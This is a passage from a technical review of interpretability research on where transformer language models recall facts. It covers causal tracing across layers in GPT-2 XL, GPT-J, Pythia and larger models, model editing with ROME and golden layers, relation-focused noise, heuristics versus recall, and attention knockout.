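The simplest measure of spread is the number of layers at which restoration has a strong effect. Another is the share of the model's depth those layers make up. Twelve layers are 43% of GPT-J but 25% of GPT-2 XL, so a strong effect can cover more layers in a deeper model without covering a larger share of it. "Spread" can also mean that different facts peak at different layers, even if each fact's peak is narrow.

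An average over many facts can look the same whether each fact involves many layers or only a few that differ from fact to fact. Suppose that in one model, every fact has an effect of 0.1 at each of the twelve layers from 2 to 13. In another model, each fact has an effect of 0.3 at only four layers: layers 2 to 5 for a third of the facts, 6 to 9 for another third, and 10 to 13 for the rest. In both models, the average effect is 0.1 at every layer from 2 to 13.

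Restoring a window of layers makes a site look somewhat wider than it is, because a single decisive module affects every window that contains it. With a fixed window size, this widening covers a larger share of the layers in a shallow model than in a deep one. When the window scales with depth, as in the work of Fierro and colleagues, the minimum apparent width in layers grows in proportion to depth.

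Larger models also aren't always deeper. GPT-NeoX-20B has far more parameters than GPT-2 XL but slightly fewer layers, so comparing them can't show what happens when a model gets deeper.

### A depth test with Pythia

EleutherAI's Pythia models suit a test of depth because they all share the GPT-NeoX architecture. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) traced six of them in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, a broader study of why deeper models predict text better.

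Their main evidence concerns the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. They fitted this formula to 203 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models:

L = c₁/m^α + c₂/ℓ^β + c₃/D^γ + L₀

Here m is the length of the hidden-state vector, ℓ is the number of layers, D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach. The estimated exponent for depth, β, is 1.2 ± 0.3, so the part of the loss that depends on depth roughly halves when the number of layers doubles.

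Liu and colleagues explain this by ensemble averaging, in which many layers perform much the same computation and their errors partly cancel. Suppose each of ℓ layers contributes 1/ℓ of the required change, with an independent error of variance σ²/ℓ². Their total error has variance ℓ × σ²/ℓ² = σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the squared error, so the loss falls as 1/ℓ. If the layers instead acted as small steps along a smooth path, the loss would fall as 1/ℓ³ after full training, which fits the data much worse.

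The hidden states are consistent with this account. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers rotate the hidden state by similar small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each layer rotates it less on average, roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. But these measurements were made on ordinary web text, not on factual recall specifically.

To connect averaging across layers with factual recall, Liu and colleagues suggest that layers form groups with different functions and that averaging happens within each group. Extra layers would then enlarge the existing groups. If so, the early site should cover more layers in a deeper model but about the same share of its depth.

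The experiment used a single prompt, "The Space Needle is in downtown", on Pythia models with 70 million, 160 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion weights. The smallest has 6 layers and the largest has 36. Each run added noise of three standard deviations to the subject and restored one hidden state, and the runs covered every layer and token.

Only the 12-billion-parameter model gave a usable trace. The other five assigned a negligible probability to "Seattle" even in the clean run, so the noise caused no meaningful drop for restoration to reverse.

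In Pythia-12B, restoring hidden states had strong effects in two groups of layers. In the earlier group, restoring the state at any of three subject tokens brought back much of the probability of "Seattle". In the later group, restoring it at "downtown", the last token of the prompt, also worked. The effect fluctuated from layer to layer within each group, and no single layer dominated.

Because the smaller models were no longer in the analysis, Liu and colleagues compared Pythia-12B with Meng and colleagues' published heatmaps for GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. They conclude that the number of layers in each group grows roughly in proportion to the model's depth.

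### How little one prompt can establish

This is weak evidence that the early site widens in proportion to the number of layers. The four models have between 28 and 48 layers. If the site always covered a third of them, it would span about 9 layers in GPT-J, 12 in Pythia-12B, 15 in GPT-NeoX-20B and 16 in GPT-2 XL. If it always covered 12 layers, its width would differ from these by at most four layers. That difference is hard to judge by eye, and Liu and colleagues report no widths.

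The comparison also loses Pythia's main advantage, its uniform design. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J differ from Pythia-12B in much more than depth. GPT-NeoX-20B is the closest match, but it has only 22% more layers.

The Space Needle prompt may be unusual. GPT-2 XL already showed exceptions such as "Windows Media Player", where the first word of the name decides the answer. A pattern that held for only half of facts would still appear in half of single-prompt experiments, and one prompt is not enough to estimate how much results vary between facts.

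The result that restoration works at any subject token needs particular caution. The clean hidden state at "Space" can't reflect the whole name, so if restoring it makes "Seattle" much more likely, the model may be predicting it from just "Space" and "downtown". The paper also gives the subject as "The Space Needle" in the main text but "space needle" in the appendix. If "The" is one of the three tokens, recovery there could hardly reflect knowledge of the building. In GPT-NeoX-20B, which has the same architecture, restoring subject tokens before the last one made the correct answer less likely on average.

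Liu and colleagues interpret the fluctuation within a group as redundancy. If each layer had a unique role, they argue, restoring any hidden state after the decisive layer should have the same effect, because the information is already there. But later layers also mix in information from noisy neighbouring tokens, and this interference can vary with the layer restored. Liu and colleagues also used one fixed noise sample, whereas Meng and colleagues used ten. A fixed sample gives every layer the same baseline, but it can't show whether the fluctuation would persist with a different sample.

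Hidden states retain what earlier layers added, so even a perfectly flat plateau would not show that many layers store the fact. Counting the layers that contribute requires restoring or severing the outputs of individual modules, which the Pythia experiment did not do.

A better test would be easy to design. Choe and colleagues could trace GPT-2 Small, which has only 124 million weights, because they chose prompts that it could complete. The same approach should work for most of the Pythia family if the facts are common enough. One could take a few hundred facts that all the models can recall, measure the width and peak layer for each fact separately, and see which kind of spread, if any, grows with depth.

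### Models with more than 20 billion weights

There is even less evidence for models larger than GPT-NeoX-20B. Meng and colleagues say that some effects are stronger in very large models, but GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest model they traced.

The main source for larger models is the multilingual study by Schut and colleagues. All four of its models, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed an effect at the subject and another later, so the basic two-site pattern seems to hold in models several times larger than GPT-NeoX-20B.

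The study can't show whether the early site gets wider, because it presents the traces as heatmaps, without peak layers or widths, and the four models come from different developers. Capitals are also among the best-known facts. Recall might work differently for obscure facts, many of which a model with 70 billion weights presumably knows and GPT-2 XL does not.

Schut and colleagues also interpret the two sites differently from Meng and colleagues, suggesting that the model may identify the country at the middle-layer site and recall its capital only at the later one. Their traces are consistent with both interpretations, because restoring the country's identity alone could bring back its capital.

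One of the four, Mixtral-8x22B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has several MLP modules, called experts, instead of one, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. A fact could therefore be spread over several experts within one layer, as well as across layers. The trace of Mixtral doesn't show how many experts are involved, because it restores hidden states, which combine the outputs of all the selected experts with those of the layers below.

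*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) examines individual experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which has 48 layers. It first restores the combined expert output of one layer at a time and selects layer 44, which gives the best result. It then restores the contributions of single experts in that layer, using a separate set of facts. Expert 69 contributed repeatedly, and more than other active experts in that layer.

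That experiment restores activations only at the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't test the early site. A search at the last subject token would be harder because noise on the name can make the router choose different experts. The corrupted run might then contain no output from the expert that mattered in the clean run.

None of these studies restores MLP and attention outputs separately at the last subject token in a model with more than 20 billion parameters. It is unknown whether MLP modules still have the larger effect at that token in models of this size, or whether larger models use more layers for each fact.

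Differences in confidence could also distort a comparison between model sizes. Park and Jo found the highest normalised peaks among the facts that each model predicted most confidently. If a larger model is more confident on the same prompts, its peak may therefore look sharper, whereas we would expect a flatter peak if larger models spread facts across more layers.

### Where individual facts peak in GPT-J

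The best-known evidence that facts peak at different layers comes from GPT-J, a much smaller model. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in it separately, restoring MLP outputs in windows of five layers, and recorded the layer at which each fact's effect was highest. They number layers from 1, so the range that Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues edited is layers 4 to 9 in their paper and layers 3 to 8 in this report's numbering.

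The average curve peaked between layers 4 and 9, but many facts peaked outside that range, with noticeable groups at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The average is therefore a poor guide to where any particular fact peaks. The same seems to be true of GPT-2 XL, where choosing the best MLP window for each prompt recovered much more of the answer than any fixed window.

But some of the variation in GPT-J probably comes from the measurement. For each layer, Hase and colleagues took the largest effect at any token in the prompt. A fact's peak at layer 18 may therefore come from the end of the prompt, and such a peak would not show how deep the early site is.

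Their sample also includes facts that GPT-J barely predicts as the next token, because they counted a fact as known if the correct object appeared anywhere in the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated. For one later experiment, they removed the facts whose correct answer had a probability below 2%, about a quarter of the sample, which left 489 of the 652. When the clean probability is 1.5%, differences of a tenth of a percentage point can decide which layer counts as the peak.

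The size of the restoration window also affects where the peaks appear. Hase and colleagues explain that a ten-layer window centred on layer 1 restores only five layers, while one centred on layer 5 restores all ten, so peaks cluster at layer 5. Smaller windows shift the peaks towards the first and last layers.

A peak outside the edited range can still involve layers inside it, because each window restores five layers. A window centred on layer 3, for example, restores layers 1 to 5, and layers 4 and 5 are in the edited range. Only windows centred on layer 1, or on layer 12 and above, include no layers from the range.

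Hase and colleagues also counted the facts with concentrated effects, meaning that no more than three layers besides the peak layer reached half of the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts, or 11%, passed. This doesn't establish that the other facts are spread over many layers in GPT-J, because the test can also reject a fact that depends on a single layer. If one module in the middle of the network were solely responsible for a fact, its effect would appear in all five windows that contain it. One window would count as the peak, and the other four would exceed the limit of three.

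The 652 traces are good evidence that the best layer varies between facts. They don't show how much it varies at the last subject token or how many layers each fact needs there.

### Why editing success does not refute the traces

The tracing effect peaks at different layers for different facts, but the peak layer barely predicts where ROME edits succeed. Hase and colleagues repeated this comparison for other editing tasks and methods. The table shows how much of the variation in edit success the choice of layer explained, alone and combined with the tracing effect.

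| Editing task | Method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a new answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a new answer, tested on paraphrased prompts | ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Make the model give the corrupted run's answer | ROME | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| Erase the correct answer | MEMIT | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Produce the correct answer despite noise on the subject | Fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

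In the first row, the high figure for the layer alone probably reflects little more than ROME's failure at the last layer. ROME failed at no other layer, so there was hardly any other variation for the tracing effect to explain.

The second and third rows avoid this problem, because the choice of layer leaves most of the variation unexplained. In those rows, the tracing effect still explains only about two percentage points more. Hase and colleagues found much the same in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and when they used only the tracing effect at the last subject token. The finding about editing is therefore robust, even though the peak layers of individual facts are noisy.

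In a transformer, an edit can succeed without changing the place where the model stored the old fact, so a successful edit at another layer doesn't necessarily contradict the traces. In one of their examples, the prompt asks where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, and the edit changes the answer from Spain to Sweden. Suppose that MLP modules near layer 6 normally add the information "Spain" to the hidden state at the end of the name. ROME could change an MLP module at layer 13 so that it adds a vector strong enough to outweigh this information before later attention modules read it. The edit would succeed even though the model had originally recalled the fact near layer 6 and the trace had measured this correctly.

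Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which an edit at one layer overrides what the model accumulates at others. They hypothesize that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They note that this is surprising because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, and rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

Tracing measures which activations carry enough information to restore an answer, while editing shows which weights can be changed to force a new one. Evidence that a trace does not measure recall would therefore have to come from other interventions on the same activations, such as knocking them out and finding that the model still gives the same answer.

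The tracing effect helped most in predicting editing success, though still very little, in the last row of the table, where the edited model had to answer from the same kind of noisy input as in causal tracing. Hase and colleagues attribute the stronger relationship to the noise, so some of what a trace measures may be specific to corrupted runs.

### One editing layer for most facts

More recent work shows that the best layer to edit depends little on the fact being edited. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) used a modified version of ROME to edit GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at each layer in turn. They compared the results of editing each fact at its own best layer with those of editing every fact at the single layer that worked best on average, which they call a golden layer.

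The table shows how accurately the edited models gave the new answer on CounterFact and on WikiBio, a dataset with much longer texts.

| Model | CounterFact, best layer for each fact | CounterFact, one fixed layer | WikiBio, best layer for each text | WikiBio, one fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100% | 98.7% | 89.0% | 82.6% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma3-12B | 100% | 100% | 93.0% | 85.4% |

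On CounterFact, choosing the best layer for each fact gains almost nothing over using one fixed layer. The gain is larger on WikiBio in two of the models. Across five datasets and three models, Datta and colleagues mark the difference as statistically insignificant in six of 15 cases, though they count only five in the text. Because a fixed layer can never beat the best layer for each fact, the size of the gap matters more than whether it is significant.

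The position of the good layers varied between models but changed little between datasets. Several layers often did about equally well. On zsRE, a dataset of questions, layers picked at random averaged 95.8% accuracy in LLaMA2-7B, compared with 96.3% for a layer chosen by the group's own method. The choice of layer still matters in some models. In Gemma3-12B, random layers reached only 82.0%, compared with 95.4% for the chosen layer.

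Causal tracing did not reliably find a golden layer. On WikiBio, the layers it selected gave an accuracy of 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma3-12B, well below that of the best fixed layers in the table.

A golden layer is compatible with the scattered peaks in GPT-J. Editing one fixed layer can change the model's answers for nearly all facts, without overwriting them where they are stored, if the layer's output reaches the hidden state in time to override the old answer. Datta and colleagues suggest that golden layers reflect an uneven distribution of editable knowledge across the network. But a layer could also be golden because its position lets a strong new signal through, whether or not the model stored the old facts there.

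## How the relation and the kind of prompt change the pattern

Some of the variation between facts may come from the relation and the kind of prompt. CounterFact covers about 34 relations, from birthplaces to software developers, and an average over all of them can't show whether a model recalls an employer in the same way as a native language. CounterFact also mixes prompts that require the model to recall a fact with prompts whose answer it could guess from the wording.

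### Comparing relations with dated facts

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives a breakdown by relation for facts that change over time. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct completion, but adding "In 2010" makes it Real Madrid and adding "In 2020" makes it Juventus. The prompts come from TempLAMA, a dataset of facts dated between 2010 and 2020. The four models are Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek's 8B distilled Llama model.

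They ran two prompts that differed only in the year and, instead of adding noise, copied the hidden state of the last subject token from one run into the other. The copied state raised the logit of the answer for the year it came from and lowered the logit of the other year's answer. It hardly affected the subject's remaining answers, such as a player's other clubs. The effect peaked in the middle layers of all four models. A generic signal for the year, estimated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of this effect, so the state contains year-specific information about the particular subject.

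The year reaches the answer by a second route. Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year in nine neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the year lowered the probability of the correct answer most in the early-to-middle layers. Blocking the last token of the prompt from attending to it had an effect from the middle layers onward.

This direct route depends on MLP modules at the last token. When the group transferred only the information attention had moved from the year, they recovered 37% to 49% of the logit difference between the two runs, depending on the model. When they also froze the MLP outputs at the last token, they recovered at most 1%. The original account, in which late attention copies an already complete answer, does not describe this route.

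To compare the routes, the group let only the subject's tokens or only the last token attend to the year. They measured how much each route increased the correct answer's lead over the answer for another year. The two gains added up to nearly the gain with both routes open, so each route's contribution to a relation can be given as a share of the total. The ranges in the table show how these shares vary across models.

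| Relation | Share of the gain through the subject | Effect of copying the subject's state | Effect of the direct route through MLP modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position held | 64% to 75% | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.16 to 0.23 |
| Employer | About 50% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Member of sports team | 20% to 46% | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.43 to 0.68 |
| Owned by (three models) | 14% to 34% | Not reported | Not reported |

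Within each model, the shares for "position held" and "member of sports team" differ by 29 to 44 percentage points. Between models, the share differs by at most 11 points for "position held" and 26 points for "member of sports team". The relation therefore affects the share more than the choice of model does here. Two studies could trace the same model and get different results because one used more questions about sports teams.

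These results concern how the year selects an answer. What the model knows about Ronaldo regardless of the year is the same in both runs, so comparing them can't show where the model recalls it. Niwa and colleagues report the size of the effects for each relation but not the layers where they peak. In all their prompts, the year comes first. If it came after the subject, the subject's tokens could not attend to it, so the year could not affect the answer through them.

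### Attention heads and neurons

The relation also affects which attention heads read the subject's state. Niwa and colleagues found the heads whose attention to the last subject token changed more with the relation than with the year. Removing what these heads read from that token changed the model's top answer for 52% to 67% of prompts, compared with 8% to 12% for similar heads chosen at random.

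Relations with few possible answers might depend on fewer attention heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) offers indirect evidence on this. Popovič and Färber trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the outputs of individual heads just before the model named the object. The probes identified which of 16 relations a text expresses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of".

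The probes had higher precision for relations with fewer distinct objects in Wikidata, a public database of facts. They also had higher precision when 95% of their evidence came from fewer heads. These correlations don't establish that relations with fewer objects use fewer heads, because two quantities can each correlate with precision without correlating with each other. The number of heads also describes the probe, as Popovič and Färber point out, and a probe may need only a few heads even if the model uses many. The probes read attention outputs at the point of prediction, so they provide no evidence about MLP modules at the subject.

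In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradients to find individual MLP neurons that strongly influenced an answer, then counted those that did so in at least 70% of the prompts for a fact. In Llama-2-7B, they found an average of 18.1 such neurons for employers, 7.5 for native languages and 0.24 for birthplaces.

These counts depend heavily on the cutoff. A second measure uses no cutoff and compares the whole pattern of influence across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives 0.60 for employers, 0.41 for native languages and 0.53 for birthplaces. The pattern is therefore more consistent for birthplaces than for native languages, even though birthplaces have far fewer shared neurons. The low count for birthplaces does not show that a model recalls them without MLP modules.

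The corresponding counts for GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills gaps in text, are probably mislabelled. Both columns are sorted as text rather than by value, so 16.992 comes before 2.008, and the relation codes are sorted in the same way. Someone seems to have sorted the counts and the relations separately, so these columns can't be used to compare relations.

### Adding noise to the relation instead

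Two studies moved the noise from the subject to the words that express the relation. Both found strong effects at the end of the prompt and present this as a correction to the focus on the subject. But moving the noise changes what causal tracing can detect.

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", adding noise to "is in downtown" cannot affect the hidden states at "The Space Needle", which comes earlier in the prompt. The hidden state at the subject's last token, "le", is therefore the same in the clean and corrupted runs at every layer. Replacing it with its clean version changes nothing, so its indirect effect is exactly zero, even if the model recalls the whole fact there. Subject tokens can have an effect only when some of the relation's words come before them, as in "The mother tongue of Isabelle Breitman is".

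The last token of the prompt usually belongs to the relation, so noise on the relation falls directly on the token from which the model predicts its answer. In the original experiment, that token started clean and was affected only by damage passed on from the subject. Noise on the subject tests how the subject's identity reaches the answer, while noise on the relation tests how the model uses the question, so neither result can refute the other.

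*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) ran this kind of trace on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. The table shows the indirect effects in percentage points, averaged over all layers.

| Restored token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the subject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Middle relation tokens | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
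| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

The group concludes that the last relation token is decisive in all three models. In their prompts, this is also the final token, so a strong effect there is expected. The near-zero values at the subject are not evidence against the early site. In Llama-2-7B, the effect at the last relation token is larger than elsewhere but still tiny. The paper reports neither how much the noise lowered the probability nor a normalised effect, so the small value could mean that the noise barely disrupted Llama or that restoration rarely worked.

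At each layer of GPT-2 XL, *Relation Also Knows* converts the hidden state at the last token into its 50 most probable tokens and counts those that are plausible answers to the type of question. For "is a native speaker of", these include "English", "Arabic" and "Hindi". The share of such tokens rises until layer 36 and then levels off. Blocking MLP modules at the last token reduces this share much more than blocking attention does. MLP modules there seem to help the model narrow down the kind of answer, which is different from recalling a fact about a particular person.

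Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, traced 1,207 facts with noise added to the relation tokens. They report strong effects in three places: the last layers at the final token, the early layers at the noisy relation tokens, and the middle attention layers at the last relation token. An earlier paper, *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023), describes a trace with the same number of facts and names GPT-2 XL as the model.

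The first two effects follow largely from the method. A clean hidden state in the last layers at the final token almost determines the prediction, and a clean state in the early layers at a noisy token removes the noise before it can spread. The attention effect is more interesting. With the question obscured, attention may retrieve the wrong information about the subject, and restoring its output would correct this. Wei and colleagues instead conclude that attention modules store knowledge about relations, but a restoration effect alone can't show that.

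The two studies seem to disagree about the earlier relation tokens, where Wei and colleagues found strong effects and *Relation Also Knows* found almost none. Averaging over layers could explain the disagreement. If restoring a token raises the answer's probability by one percentage point at three of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and has no effect at the others, the average effect across all layers is 0.06 points, the value in the table.

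### What edits at the two positions affect

The side effects of an edit show what the hidden state at a position distinguishes, although edits can't show where a model stored a fact. When *Relation Also Knows* used ROME to make GPT-2 XL call Lionel Messi a native speaker of Chinese, the model also placed him at the club Shanghai Shenhua. ROME acts on the representation of the subject, and in this prompt the subject comes before the question, so its representation can't reflect what is being asked.

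The paper proposes an alternative, RETS, which edits an MLP module at layer 36 so that it responds to the last token of the prompt. RETS includes a constraint meant to protect facts about other subjects. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL still preferred the original answer to questions the edit should not have affected.

| Editing method | Other questions about the same subject | Same question about other subjects |
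|---|---|---|
| ROME | 41.1% | 76.0% |
| RETS without the constraint | 86.9% | 35.1% |
| RETS | 78.5% | 68.6% |

ROME edits often spread to other facts about the same subject, while RETS edits made without the method's constraint spread to other subjects. This fits the idea that the early site mainly represents the prompt's subject and the last token strongly represents what is being asked about it. That idea also explains why the two kinds of noise highlight different places.

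Wei and colleagues use editing experiments to argue that models store entities and relations separately. In GPT-2 XL, ROME edits made from the relation's side succeeded on only 27.9% of the entity tests, while edits from the entity's side succeeded on 96.1% of the relation tests. Separate storage doesn't explain this asymmetry well, because if storage were separate, one would expect edits to transfer poorly in both directions.

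### Recall, heuristics and guesses

A model can answer correctly without recalling the fact, as GPT-2 XL may have done with Madame de Montesson. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds separate sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, grouped by how each model probably reached its answer.

They sorted answers to factual prompts mainly by consistency and by how well known the subject was. An answer counted as consistent if it was among the model's three most probable tokens for at least five paraphrases of the question. They measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views, with a threshold of 1,000.

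- **Exact recall:** the subject is well known, and the answer is consistent, correct and not one that the group's filters attribute to a shortcut. GPT-2 XL completes "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" with "Singapore".
- **Heuristics:** the subject is invented, so the model can't remember it, but the answer is still consistent. GPT-2 XL makes the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi a citizen of Japan.
- **Guesswork:** the subject is obscure, and the answer appears for only one paraphrase. GPT-2 XL says that Sonar Kollektiv, a record label from Berlin, originated in Russia.
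- **Generic text:** the next word isn't a fact at all. GPT-2 XL completes "Walker added an immense amount of material to the" with "book".

The group traced 1,000 prompts of each kind, following the token the model predicted even when it was false. They normalised the effects and capped them between −1 and 1. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL.

| Kind of prompt | Last subject token | Last prompt token |
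|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Clear MLP peak in the middle layers | Much smaller late effect than for guesses or generic text |
| Heuristics | Some effect, but no decisive site | No decisive site |
| Guesswork | No clear MLP peak | Strong effect in the late layers |
| Generic text | No important MLP effect | Strong effect in the late layers |

The early MLP site appeared clearly only for exact recall. Saynova and colleagues reach the same conclusions for both Llama 2 models, though they plot the traces without listing peak layers. These results are good evidence for the original finding because the site is clearest for the prompts most likely to require memory.

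To test how distinct the four patterns are in each model, the group trained a small neural network to identify the kind of prompt from its trace. Its accuracy was 73% for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, compared with 25% for random guessing. It misclassified 52 of 250 exact-recall traces as heuristics in GPT-2 XL, but only 17 in Llama 2 7B. Traces of recall and of shortcuts therefore differ on average, but a single trace does not reliably show which one the model used, especially in GPT-2 XL.

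An experiment that adds no noise supports the same distinction. Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL. The probability of the predicted token fell by up to 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, and it hardly fell for heuristics.

### How much of the difference comes from the sorting

Some of the contrast was inevitable, because choosing prompts in which the subject doesn't matter removes the early site. The word after "an immense amount of material to the" barely depends on who Walker is, so adding noise to "Walker" changes the prediction little and leaves little for restoration to recover. The same is true when the model uses a heuristic that ignores the subject. For example, GPT-2 XL predicts that Balo Windhair, an invented person, is a citizen of Canada. The group's filter classifies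 this as an effect of the prompt because the model makes a similar prediction for "he" or "she".

Confidence could explain another part of the difference. The main traces use the prompts whose predictions have the highest probabilities in each group. When Saynova and colleagues used low-probability predictions instead, the effect at the last token grew. Predictions for exact-recall prompts generally have higher probabilities than those for the other prompts, so the comparison doesn't fully separate recall from confidence.

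The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL also contains only 191 different facts, expressed in 1,322 prompts. A trace of 1,000 prompts therefore includes many paraphrases of the same fact, so its results are less certain than they would be with 1,000 different facts. The sets for Llama 2 7B and 13B are more varied, with 580 and 601 facts.

These distinctions matter because many replications use CounterFact. Saynova and colleagues examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL is known to complete correctly. They flagged 510 that the model may complete using heuristics, and found only about 478 that had a well-known subject and no sign of a shortcut. Some prompts give the answer away, such as "professionally plays the sport of ice", which leads to "hockey" for almost any subject. For 22 prompts, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely.

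The figure of 510 probably overstates how often GPT-2 XL used a shortcut, because the filter shows only that one was available. To detect bias from a person's name, the group asked the model in which country or city the full name was common. For a famous person, the model might answer by recalling facts about that person.

When the group combined 330 exact-recall prompts with 340 heuristics and 330 guesses, the average still showed an MLP peak at the last subject token, although the heuristics and guesses, two-thirds of the sample, had no clear peak on their own. Finding the early site in an average therefore doesn't establish that the site matters for most prompts. A model can also appear to lack a strong early site because its sample contains more guesses.

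### Grammatical agreement

To test whether the two-site pattern is specific to facts, Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL. In one of their tasks, a noun must match an earlier word in number. For example, "Tracy praises those lucky" should be followed by "guys", not "guy". They added noise to the word that determines the correct form, here "those", and otherwise used the same settings as Meng and colleagues.

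For facts, Niu and colleagues' average traces reproduced the early MLP site and the late attention site, but also showed a weaker MLP effect at the late site. In some individual facts, MLP modules had strong effects at both sites. Niu and colleagues conclude that the division of labour between MLP and attention modules is less stable than the original study suggested. The averages support a modest version of this claim, in which the pattern is real but MLP effects aren't confined to the early site.

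For agreement between "those" and a noun, the pattern disappeared. For agreement between a subject and its verb, the pattern was less distinct and the two kinds of module peaked in the reverse order. The effect of attention was strongest near layer 25 (relative depth 0.52), and that of MLP modules at layers 30 to 35 (0.63 to 0.73).

This result is weak evidence against the account of factual recall. The word "those" already indicates a plural, so the model doesn't need to look anything up, whereas "Space Needle" doesn't contain "Seattle". If the early MLP site reflects a lookup, we would expect it to be weaker or absent for agreement. The result does count against the idea that transformers generally complete sentences using MLP modules followed by attention.

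Niu and colleagues suggest that facts and grammar may share one mechanism. They found that the influential neurons for both lie mostly in the top layers of BERT, but neurons in the same layers can take part in different computations, so location alone doesn't establish a shared mechanism. Their traces of GPT-2 XL also show different patterns for facts and agreement, which suggests that the two tasks use the modules differently, at least in that model.

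## The late site: how the answer reaches the end of the prompt

Most replications focus on the early site because Meng and colleagues had considered the late one unsurprising. Fierro and colleagues point out that the late effect is unsurprising for hidden states but not necessarily for attention outputs.

Restoring a clean hidden state at the last token of the prompt in the top layers brings back the answer, whatever the task. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) shows this with prompts that require no stored knowledge. In "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", for example, the model only has to repeat "actor". The researchers copied in hidden states from a version of the prompt about a linguist. In three autoregressive models, this changed the answer at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones.

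Attention outputs are more informative. Noise on the subject leaves the last token's own embedding clean, so the damage can reach the last token only through attention. Restoring the attention outputs of all layers there would also give the MLP modules clean input, and the clean probability would return exactly. Some attention effect at the last token is therefore inevitable, but it could occur at different depths. Attention could copy the subject's name to the last token in the lowest layers, and the MLP modules there could then recall the fact. In GPT-2 XL, the attention effect peaks near layer 32, which suggests that much of the transfer happens late, after the MLP modules at the subject have had their effect.

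### Blocking attention in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

Geva and colleagues tested the transfer without noise, using attention knockout. In each attention head, the last token gives every token c in the prompt a weight:

A(c) = exp(s(c)) / Σₖ exp(s(k))

The score s(c) depends on the hidden states of c and the last token. Setting it to −∞ makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from c to the last token in that layer, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1. The group blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, using about 1,200 CounterFact prompts for each model.

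Blocking the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. The other tokens before the last one express the relation, and blocking all of them lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues conclude that information about the relation reaches the last token before information about the subject does.

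Part of these drops is unrelated to facts, because both models rely heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it is. When the group left attention to that token intact, the drop from blocking the rest of the subject was at most 40% in GPT-2 XL. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks still appeared in the same order. The subject's peak also stayed in the same layers whether the subject came before or after the relation, although the relation's effect was more spread out when the relation came first.

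The experiment also supports the claim about the last subject token. The model usually still made the same prediction when the last token of the prompt could attend to only that part of the name. If it could attend to only an earlier part, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50% to 100%.

### Enrichment, propagation and extraction

Geva and colleagues use these and other experiments to describe recall in three steps. MLP modules enrich the subject's representation, information about the relation moves to the last token, and attention at the last token extracts the answer from the subject's enriched representation.

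The group's evidence for enrichment is that knocking out early MLP outputs removed most of the subject-related words from the last subject token's hidden state. Without the knockout, nearly half of the 50 most probable words at that token in the upper layers also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list at layer 40 includes "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

For extraction, the table shows how often a module's top-ranked word at the last token matched the model's final answer in at least one layer.

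| Module and intervention | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Attention, subject tokens blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention, all other tokens blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| MLP modules, nothing blocked | 31.3% | 41.0% |

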